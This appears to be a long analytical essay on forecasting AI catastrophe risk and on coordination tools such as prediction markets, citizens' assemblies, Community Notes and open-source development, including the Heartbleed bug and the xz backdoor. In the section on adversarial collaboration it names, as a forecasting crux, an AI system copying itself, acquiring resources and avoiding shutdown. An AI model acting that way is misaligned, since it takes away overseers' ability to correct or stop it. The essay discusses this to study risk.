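The largest test of forecasting on AI risk took place in 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that participants were rewarded both for their own accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

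After four months, the AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Few participants changed their minds much, even the most active ones.

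Results on the short-term questions now give some idea of who understood AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Four of the 38 concerned AI benchmarks, and AI did better on all of them than most forecasters had expected. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

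| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' smaller errors are weak evidence that they were right to worry more about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk. The four benchmarks also all rose with the same wave of progress, so the results on them are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

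Individual forecasters in the tournament, including experts, failed to beat either of two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula. A government that wants to know how capable AI will be next year may do better to start by extrapolating the current trend than by commissioning a panel of forecasters.

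Alexander thinks the problem with forecasting AI has persisted, and that both top human forecasters and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. One miss Alexander cites is from the summer of 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Bad luck could explain any single miss like this, but it would not explain why most of the misses underestimate progress. Alexander reports that some experts deny there is a problem.

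The direction of the error matters when forecasts serve as a warning system. Mechanisms for slowing or stopping AI development take time to build. If forecasters predict that AI advances will come later than they do, governments that rely on those forecasts will start too late, however accurate the same forecasters are about elections and interest rates.

### Why argument did not close the gap

One explanation for the stalemate in 2022 was that participants had dozens of questions and little time for each. So in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

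Both groups looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to a top crux to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project.

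The two groups agreed more closely about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a collapse in population or well-being. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such harm could happen. This should help coordination, because people who disagree about timing may still both want the option to slow AI development, although those who expect the danger in a few centuries have little reason to work on creating that option now.

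Events seem to have done more than argument to bring forecasters' views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, panellists rated how much AI would change society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 points to 0.17. The scale measures impact rather than danger, so the groups may still disagree about extinction as much as before.

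The panel also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median arrival date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. Individual experts were very unsure, typically giving a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065.

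One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts soon looked cautious. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

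### Betting on the end of the world

Waiting until 2100 will not show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% was the better estimate of the probability of extinction by then. If humanity survives, the Brier scores will be 0.00001 and 0.0009, a difference too small to matter when averaged with scores on other questions. If it doesn't, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Yet the experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', and a policy that is justified at 3% may not be at 0.38%.

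A prediction market can't estimate the risk of human extinction, because a contract that paid $1 if it happened would be worthless to a buyer who turned out to be right. Even someone who thought extinction had a 50% chance should pay nothing for it. The price would stay near zero however likely traders thought extinction was, and a government that read the price as a probability would conclude that there was no danger.

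After a smaller disaster, people would still be alive to collect on their contracts. Over long periods, though, interest obscures the information in the price. If money can earn 4% a year after inflation, a dollar in 2100 is worth about five cents today, so a contract that pays a dollar then if a disaster with a 20% chance has occurred should cost roughly one cent.

Pessimists can get around the first problem by taking the money in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. A pessimist who is right benefits by spending the money before the world ends. But the lender has to trust the pessimist to repay, and whether the bet is worthwhile depends on what else the money could earn. A lender who could make 3% a year elsewhere,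 after inflation, would break even if humanity had a 73% chance of surviving. At 5.5%, survival would have to be practically certain.

Tournament organisers have tried rewarding people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Similarly, the panel's question about artificial general intelligence asks when most panellists will agree that such a system exists. Questions like this can resolve, but forecasters do well on them by anticipating the consensus, which may be mistaken. The questions are also easy to misread, and the institute corrected its report *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out an error in how it had presented one of them.

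An AI forecaster doesn't need a reward, so anyone can ask it for the probability of extinction. It is harder to know whether to believe the answer. The main reason to trust it would be its record on short-term questions such as elections and car sales, but among the humans in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no relation to beliefs about long-term risk.

### Asking a market whether to pause

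Policymakers need to know both how likely a catastrophe is and whether a policy would make it less likely. A decision market is meant to estimate the policy's effect using two sets of contracts. For a pause in AI development, one set pays out if a catastrophe occurs with a pause, and the other if it occurs without one. Traders get their money back on the contracts whose condition isn't met. If the price is lower with a pause than without one, a pause appears to reduce the risk.

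That reading can be badly wrong even if every trader is well informed and honest. In Alexander's example, voters may turn to the opposition because the economy is already doing badly. A market could then correctly link an opposition victory to a bad economy the next year, even though the victory did nothing to cause it.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose dangerous and safe worlds are equally likely, and "catastrophe" means a disaster that leaves people alive to settle the contracts. A pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20% in a dangerous world and from 4% to 2% in a safe one. Governments see some warning signs, so they pause in 80% of dangerous worlds and only 10% of safe ones. Traders must set prices before those signs appear. Out of 1,000 such worlds, the numbers would be as follows.

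| Kind of world | Worlds with a pause | Catastrophes among them | Worlds without a pause | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 400 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| Safe | 50 | 1 | 450 | 18 |
| Total | 450 | 81 | 550 | 58 |

A catastrophe happens in 81 of the 450 worlds with a pause, so the market correctly prices it at 18%. Without a pause, it happens in 58 of 550, or about 10.5%. A pause halves the risk in every world, but the prices make it appear to raise the risk by more than two thirds because most pauses happen in worlds that were already dangerous.

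A government that took these prices as advice would do harm. When governments pause as described, 139 of the 1,000 worlds (about 14%) end in catastrophe. That figure would rise to 22% if governments concluded from the market that pausing is dangerous and never paused, and fall to 11% if they always paused. Once traders realised that no pause was coming, they would also have no reason to price the pause contracts carefully, since they would expect to get their money back whatever they paid.

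The distortion would disappear if traders knew which kind of world they were in. In a dangerous world, they would price catastrophe at 20% with a pause and 40% without one. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could get close to this by working through every combination of relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but might only cost an AI user somewhat more in fees. The conditions would have to include whatever leads governments to pause, though, and some of that may be secret, such as unpublished test results from an AI company.

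It is also uncertain how well AI systems handle conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters.

Researchers at the institute are now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect and compare it with the forecast. Real governments cannot replay a decision, but they could remove the distortion by letting a coin toss decide whether to pause. Pauses would then be equally common in dangerous and safe worlds, and the prices would be the correct 11% and 22%. Traders would need to believe that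 the coin might really decide, and it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that for frontier AI.

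## What governments and companies did with the tools

A forecast can be accurate without affecting any decision. Several companies and the US and British governments have run forecasting systems in which their own staff made forecasts on the organization's own questions. There are few clear cases of anyone acting on these forecasts, even though the people in charge had easy access to them, which should have made them easier to use.

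### Prediction markets inside companies

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and the basic-materials company Koch Industries. Staff traded with points or play money, for small prizes or a place on a leaderboard. The last column compares the market's average squared error with that of the company's experts.

| Company | What staff forecast | Traders | Market's squared error |
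|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Quarterly company goals, such as user numbers and launch dates | 1,465 | 27% lower |
| Ford | Weekly vehicle sales and the appeal of new features | 902 | 26% lower |
| Koch | Economic figures, commodity prices and political events | 57 | 8% to 9% lower |

Ford's sales market was compared with the strongest expert forecasts, because Ford's experts forecast sales to plan production. The market's squared error was 26% lower than the experts', which makes its typical miss about 14% smaller. But the comparison covers only 13 weeks, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the "expert forecast" was only the ranges or thresholds that someone knowledgeable had chosen when setting up the contracts, perhaps without much effort.

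The best evidence that prediction markets influenced decisions at Google is an anecdote. The company had a goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project and missed it six quarters in a row, as traders had predicted. At a company-wide meeting, one of Google's leaders joked about the lack of "brown-nosing" in the betting, then said that management had looked into the problem and changed its plans for the team. Google met the goal that quarter. Six failures might have prompted the change even without the markets. Cowgill and Zitzewitz wanted to test the markets' influence by choosing at random which goals would get a market, but Google had too few suitable goals to detect a realistic effect.

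Ford said in 2011 that trading in its features market had led it to decide against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier. This was the least accurate market in the study. Its early prices were much too high for features that employees felt lukewarm about and focus groups later turned down. A low price is more believable in a market that tends to price too high, so Ford was probably right to drop both features. But focus groups eventually saw every feature in the markets that the study analysed, so Ford might have dropped the two without any trading.

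Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble for a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have preferred a vaguer measure of their own performance, or they may have known about the trouble and wanted to keep it from staff. A market price that points to failure can also count as inside information, which might oblige a company to stop employees trading its shares or to tell investors early. Google avoided this problem by running no markets on the goals that most affected its share price, such as advertising revenue.

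The four cases are anonymous, so nobody can check them. The managers acted against the market because of what it predicted, so if the cases are typical, better accuracy would not have helped. An AI company might likewise welcome a market on next quarter's sales but close one on whether its next model will pass a safety test.

Google's first prediction market wound down after its founders left, according to *Mantic Monday*. Employees started another in 2020, but those who spoke to the newsletter saw no evidence that executives gave it much attention.

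### American intelligence agencies

In 2003 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a prediction market on geopolitical events and closed it the same year, amid controversy about people betting on national security.

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened in 2010, ran on a classified network and used points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one interviewee's estimate that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in its whole existence.

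The Good Judgment Project's forecasts were even more accurate, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to use that kind of poll in a finished report. The agencies did circulate the project's training course to analysts, so its methods may have had more influence than its forecasts.

No office wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that the agency should develop new methods rather than operate them, and the funding ended in 2020.

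Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why this happened. Fifteen gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic incentives, 14 to decision-makers' lack of interest and 12 to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned a lack of transparency. These counts are rough because the researchers asked how to make future programmes last, then sorted the answers into categories they had chosen beforehand.

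The interviewees' explanations are more useful than the counts. Analysts gained nothing by citing the crowd, and they had reason to dislike a market that gives a junior employee's view as much weight as a senior expert's and keeps a record of who was wrong. One interviewee thought that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another complained that the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

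Many interviewees thought that a single powerful supporter could change this. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have a reason to supply it. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the forecast and explain any disagreement with it, although others expected analysts to treat this as a formality.

*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) found that some earlier American forecasting programmes had advanced the science without a clear user in mind. Others stalled after the funded research stage because there was no money for routine use. The paper recommended putting the next platform in a central office and giving explicit percentages in reports instead of words such as "likely", which can mean anything from 55% to 80% in the official vocabulary of American intelligence.

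That next platform, INFER, began in 2021, and the research organisation RAND later took it over. RAND (2025) hoped to make it the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy questions. INFER has since closed, and RAND keeps its website as an archive. A policy memo, FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence*, urges the intelligence agencies to resume crowd forecasting, explicitly as a complement to ordinary analysis.

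### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government's forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year, though only about 200 took part regularly in any month. Participants could use only public information, so officials could log in from home. The head of the government's intelligence assessment profession ran the tournament. INFER (2023) announced that its own platform and Cosmic Bazaar would compare forecasts on a shared set of science and technology questions.

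Ciocca and colleagues considered Cosmic Bazaar a success. The clearest example of its influence comes from the Economist article, as quoted in the forum thread *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*. In October 2020, forecasts suggested that the risk of jihadist activity in Mozambique was greater than officials had thought. Others in government then looked at the country more closely, and the forecasts proved right. The tournament seems to have drawn officials' attention to Mozambique when the pandemic was absorbing most of it. It is unknown whether the tournament changed British policy there.

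*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former Treasury adviser who has worked with several departments on forecasting, says Britain has since closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar. The adviser's account of how advice reaches a minister helps explain why such tools struggle. Officials who clear a document may send it back as too technical if it contains a bare percentage. Senior officials are also often unsure which risks to ask about, so a precise answer to someone else's question is of little use to them.

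The adviser thinks forecasting is most valuable when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 points apart, because vague words like "likely" would have hidden the disagreement. The adviser now runs an organisation that gives forecasting workshops, and so stands to gain from the view that funders should pay for workshops instead of platforms. But the point about hidden disagreement fits the American interviews, and it suggests that a tool could improve decisions even if nobody cites its output.

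Public forecasts have also had limited influence on institutions. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), an essay by the person who created Google's second market, finds real demand for forecasts of wars and other immediate risks, largely because news organisations report them. But no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted the weekly Covid markets that Kalshi opened in 2021. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact", according to an author who used to work there. The essay also considers today's markets on AI too poor to help anyone choose a regulation.

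### Polis and vTaiwan

Public deliberation has sometimes had more effect, perhaps because a government that ignores thousands of voters suffers politically. The best-known software example is Taiwan's use of Polis, an open-source program in which people write short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Participants can't reply to one another, which removes most opportunities to quarrel.

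The program treats the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It uses a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. It then divides the people on the map into a few clusters. The clusters come entirely from the votes, so nobody has to declare a party or ideology.

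Polis looks for common ground by scoring each statement, multiplying the rates of agreement in each group. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and another 20%. A statement that 95% of the large group and 10% of the small group support has 78% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49. (The real formula also adjusts slightly for statements with few votes.) A large majority therefore can't push a statement to the top by itself, and people have a reason to write statements that the other side might accept.

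Volunteer programmers set up vTaiwan, a consultation process that used Polis, after a minister asked for their help. In 2015 it covered Uber, whose unlicensed drivers had angered the taxi industry. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but large majorities of both groups wanted passenger insurance, properly licensed drivers and better service from ordinary taxis. Officials then discussed these points with Uber and taxi representatives in a public meeting, and in 2016 the government adopted rules that let licensed taxis work through apps.

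The government already regarded Uber's service as illegal, so it would probably have acted in some way without vTaiwan. The consultation more likely influenced the content of the rules, by showing that people supported something between a ban and no regulation. Uber still fought the government over fines and left the country for a few weeks in 2017. vTaiwan's organisers have said that about 80% of the 26 issues it had handled by 2018 led to government action. That measure is generous, because "action" need not mean adopting what participants wanted. Ministries were free to ignore the results, and the process lost momentum after 2018.

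### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and vote on recommendations. Ireland has used assemblies on divisive questions. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended a referendum on same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved the change in 2015. In 2017, 64% of an assembly of 99 citizens voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee considered the assembly's proposals, and in 2018 about 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. Parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

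Opinion polls already showed majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention met, so the reform would probably have come anyway, perhaps later. The assembly on abortion may have mattered more. Politicians had avoided the subject for years, and many expected the public to accept only narrow exceptions to the ban.

The wider public may not agree with an assembly's recommendations. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments on the family and care that followed from an assembly on gender equality. The government had changed the assembly's proposed wording, so it is hard to say whether voters rejected the assembly's ideas or the government's version of them.

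The best available count of adoption comes from a 2020 survey of deliberative processes by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In about three quarters of the 55 cases with data, public authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations. That share may overstate adoption, because the OECD had collected nearly 300 cases, and authorities that ignore an assembly have less reason to record what they did with its advice. Many cases were also local, on subjects such as planning, where the authority may already have wanted to act.

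Such counts also depend on what qualifies as adoption. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on almost all of the 149 proposals from France's climate convention "without filter". The government and its critics later gave very different figures for how many had been adopted, depending largely on whether they included proposals that ministers had weakened.

### Community Notes

X's Community Notes avoids most of these problems, because no official or executive decides whether to accept each result. Users rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the software tries to explain every rating with a simple sum:

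predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all these quantities from the pattern of ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The basic rule is to show a note if its helpfulness term reaches 0.40.

For example, suppose raters form two equal camps with viewpoints of −1 and +1, none is unusually generous, and the overall average is 0.5. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, a note viewpoint of +0.5 or −0.5 fully explains the ratings, so the note's helpfulness is zero. If both camps rate it 1, viewpoint explains none of the gap between their ratings and the average, so the note's helpfulness is 0.5 and it appears. Like Polis, the rule rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

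Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post fell by about 46% after it received a note, compared with similar posts that had none. Over the whole life of the post, the reduction was only about 12%, because most sharing happens early. Thomas Renault and colleagues found that a note cut later reposts by almost half, but that notes typically took around 15 hours to appear. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no clear drop in overall engagement with misleading posts when the system was introduced. Most proposed notes never appear, often because too few people from different camps agree on them.

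The example gives some hope that organizations will act on the results of these tools, since X agreed in advance to publish whatever the rule selects. But X gave up little by agreeing, and it can change the rule at any time. The delay would matter more in AI policy if decision-makers had to act within days of a warning.

### What AI companies asked the public

Three AI developers have used tools of this kind on their own products. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out ways for the public to help set rules for AI behaviour. One team included people from vTaiwan. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not be binding. The programme's clearest product was a new team at OpenAI to continue the work. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its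 models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and rejected or postponed other changes.

Anthropic used public input to train a model. In its Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 Americans used Polis in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

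That model was for research only. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of Claude 3, a commercial model released in 2024. This is a small change, but the public process probably deserves the credit, because the company's earlier constitution did not include that principle.

Meta's 2023 Community Forum, which Goyal and colleagues analysed, was a deliberative poll on generative AI in four countries. Participants considered how chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem. Meta said the results would inform its work but did not promise to follow them, and it is hard to trace any particular change in its products to the forum.

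All three exercises were about how a finished product should treat its users. None of the companies asked the public how fast it should make its models more capable, whether it should train the next one, or what evidence of danger should make it stop. A common rule would cover those decisions, and a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its rivals. Anthropic could add a principle on disability without that risk. The exercises are therefore little evidence that a company would accept public advice to slow down, even if the advice came from a much better process.

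## Open-source software as a record of large-scale coordination

Forecasts and citizens' assemblies produce advice, which people in power can ignore. Open-source developers largely avoid that problem because they use their coordination tools to build the software. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on. Thousands of people who have never met build it together, and many of them work for competing companies. Advocates of coordination tools could fairly claim it as their best example. How far the example applies to slowing AI development depends on what the developers are cooperating to do.

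### From a stranger's change to a shared program

Suppose a programmer finds that a program crashes on certain laptops. The programmer copies the whole project using a version-control system, usually Git, which records every change, its author and the reason for it. Mistakes in this private copy don't affect anyone else. After fixing the crash, the programmer proposes the change to the project, and automated tests check that it doesn't break anything that used to work. Other contributors read it and may ask for improvements. A maintainer, who is responsible for some or all of the code, then accepts or rejects it. If the change causes problems later, the maintainer can find it in the history and undo it.

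Contributors therefore need very little initial trust in one another. A maintainer can judge whether a proposed change is good without knowing who wrote it, and can usually reverse a bad decision easily.

The project's licence sets the legal terms. Some licences allow almost any use. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms, so a company can't sell an improved version and keep the improvements secret. Open-source licences also let anyone unhappy with the maintainers copy the project and run their own version, called a fork. Forking divides labour between the versions, but the threat of it gives maintainers a reason to listen to complaints.

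### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most web servers and all Android phones. Linus Torvalds began it in 1991 and still makes the final decisions. Contributors email their changes to the maintainers of the relevant part, such as networking, who send Torvalds the changes they accept. Each version starts with two weeks of merging new work, followed by about seven weeks of testing and fixes.

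The table shows how much the project grew within 2026. The figures for version 7.3 come from *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), and those for 6.19 come from *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026).

| Version | Released | Changes | Developers | First-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.19 | 8 February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 |
| 7.3 | 18 October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

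Linux 7.3 took in almost 300 changes a day and still came out on schedule. Competing chip makers such as AMD and Intel pay many of the developers. Each company wants Linux to run well on its own hardware, and contributing code is usually cheaper than maintaining a private version.

Torvalds wrote Git for Linux in 2005, when the project was already 14 years old and had hundreds of contributors. Git made it much easier for more people to join, but contributors already had reasons to work together.

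*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024), a Harvard Business School paper, gives the best-known estimate of what such cooperation is worth. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it puts the "supply-side" value of widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion, roughly the cost of rewriting it all once. It puts the "demand-side" value at $8.8 trillion, roughly the cost if every firm had to write its own versions of the programs it uses.

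The second figure probably overstates the loss if open source disappeared, since many firms would buy the same commercial product instead of each writing their own. It also depends heavily on the programming language Go, which accounts for more than $5 trillion of it, according to Heise's *Harvard study*. But the ratio between the figures is about 2,000 to one partly because a program needs to be written only once, however many firms use it. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that 5% of developers create 96% of the demand-side value.

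### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Contributors tend to write what they or their employers need. They have less reason to check old code, answer bug reports or relieve a tired maintainer. Two famous failures happened where this work was missing.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites. One feature let a computer send another a short message, state its length, and receive the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one character, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys. A maintainer had reviewed the contributor's code and missed the mistake, which had been in released versions for two years.

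OpenSSL then received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time. Thousands of companies relied on it, but if any one of them had paid for a thorough review, the benefit would have gone mostly to others.

The second failure was deliberate. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and Lasse Collin, a volunteer, maintained it alone for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. Other accounts, probably belonging to accomplices, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for another maintainer. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on many of the servers that installed it.

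Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processing power and traced the cause to a backdoor. He warned other developers on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), before the backdoor had reached most of the servers it could have affected. Freund found that one part of it existed only in the packaged release and not in the public record of changes, where a reviewer might have seen it.

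Open development helped Freund investigate, but nobody had planned the check that exposed the backdoor. The attacker had become a maintainer in the usual way, by doing good work until an exhausted volunteer handed over some control. A process that judges strangers by their contributions is vulnerable to an attacker willing to do two years of legitimate work before adding malicious code.

### Whether money changed the pattern

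After Heartbleed, large technology companies paid into a Linux Foundation fund that supported full-time work on OpenSSL. In a 2020 study, James Walden found that the project's activity, code quality and development practices had improved considerably. The money evidently helped OpenSSL, but ten years after Heartbleed, XZ still depended on one volunteer.

Funders have since tried to act before a disaster. The PHP Foundation (2026), which supports the programming language PHP, describes a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, and a security audit paid for by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. AI tools then brought a rush of reports and proposed changes, and *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) explains that the foundation used part of the grant to hire another developer temporarily to deal with them. PHP runs about 70% of websites, yet in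 October *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) still described PHP's security team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI has widened the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects as part of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security flaws. The security firm VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws and found many discrepancies. After five months, the ledger still covered only a small fraction of the findings. It is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

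Large companies seem to be coping with the extra work. According to Anthropic's account of the programme, one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies can move paid staff to urgent work, which a volunteer project can't do.

Although Linux has many paid developers, even its maintainers have struggled. In September, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported a steep rise in recorded kernel vulnerabilities. The total overstates the danger because, since 2024, the kernel's developers have recorded almost any fix that might affect security. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 changes merged for the next release were low-priority fixes and tidying that seemed to come from AI. He called the networking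 maintainers "completely overwhelmed", even though they used several AI models to help with review.

Language models have reduced the work of writing a code change more than the work of reviewing one. Alignment researchers could face the same problem if AI systems come to do most of their research, because someone would still have to check it.

Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that in November Torvalds thought the worst of the flood might be over for Linux. AI is also producing fixes, not just bug reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that Torvalds was encouraged by the many AI-assisted fixes in a test version of Linux 7.4. Smaller projects may wait longer for relief, because someone who understands the code still has to approve each fix.

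### PHP's emergency patches

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In one, a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave behind half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid (The PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026).

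The developers released the fixes earlier than planned, after the flaws' identification numbers leaked. Nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that no initial wave of mass break-ins had followed. Whittaker gave much of the credit to the months of coordinated disclosure before the release, when large web hosts received the fixes privately, but also thought the world had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

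The repair as a whole was slow. PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024 but could not agree on a fix. The foundation called this delay "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The need for consensus and a shortage of specialists had held up the work for months, according to *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026). The situation changed in 2026, when researchers using AI showed that attackers could exploit the flaws.

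However, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before PHP released the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On 19 November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by the incomplete October repair, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

PHP's developers all wanted a secure program and had all the usual tools for working together, but they still took two years to act on a warning that seemed theoretical. Many warnings about advanced AI will also seem theoretical until someone demonstrates the danger, and the people who receive them will have more conflicting interests.

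### Shared tools for safety research

Open-source methods are useful to alignment research itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built Inspect, a framework for evaluating AI models, and made it open source in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for putting the model through them and a method of scoring the results. If a task involves running code written by the model, Inspect can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can't damage other systems.

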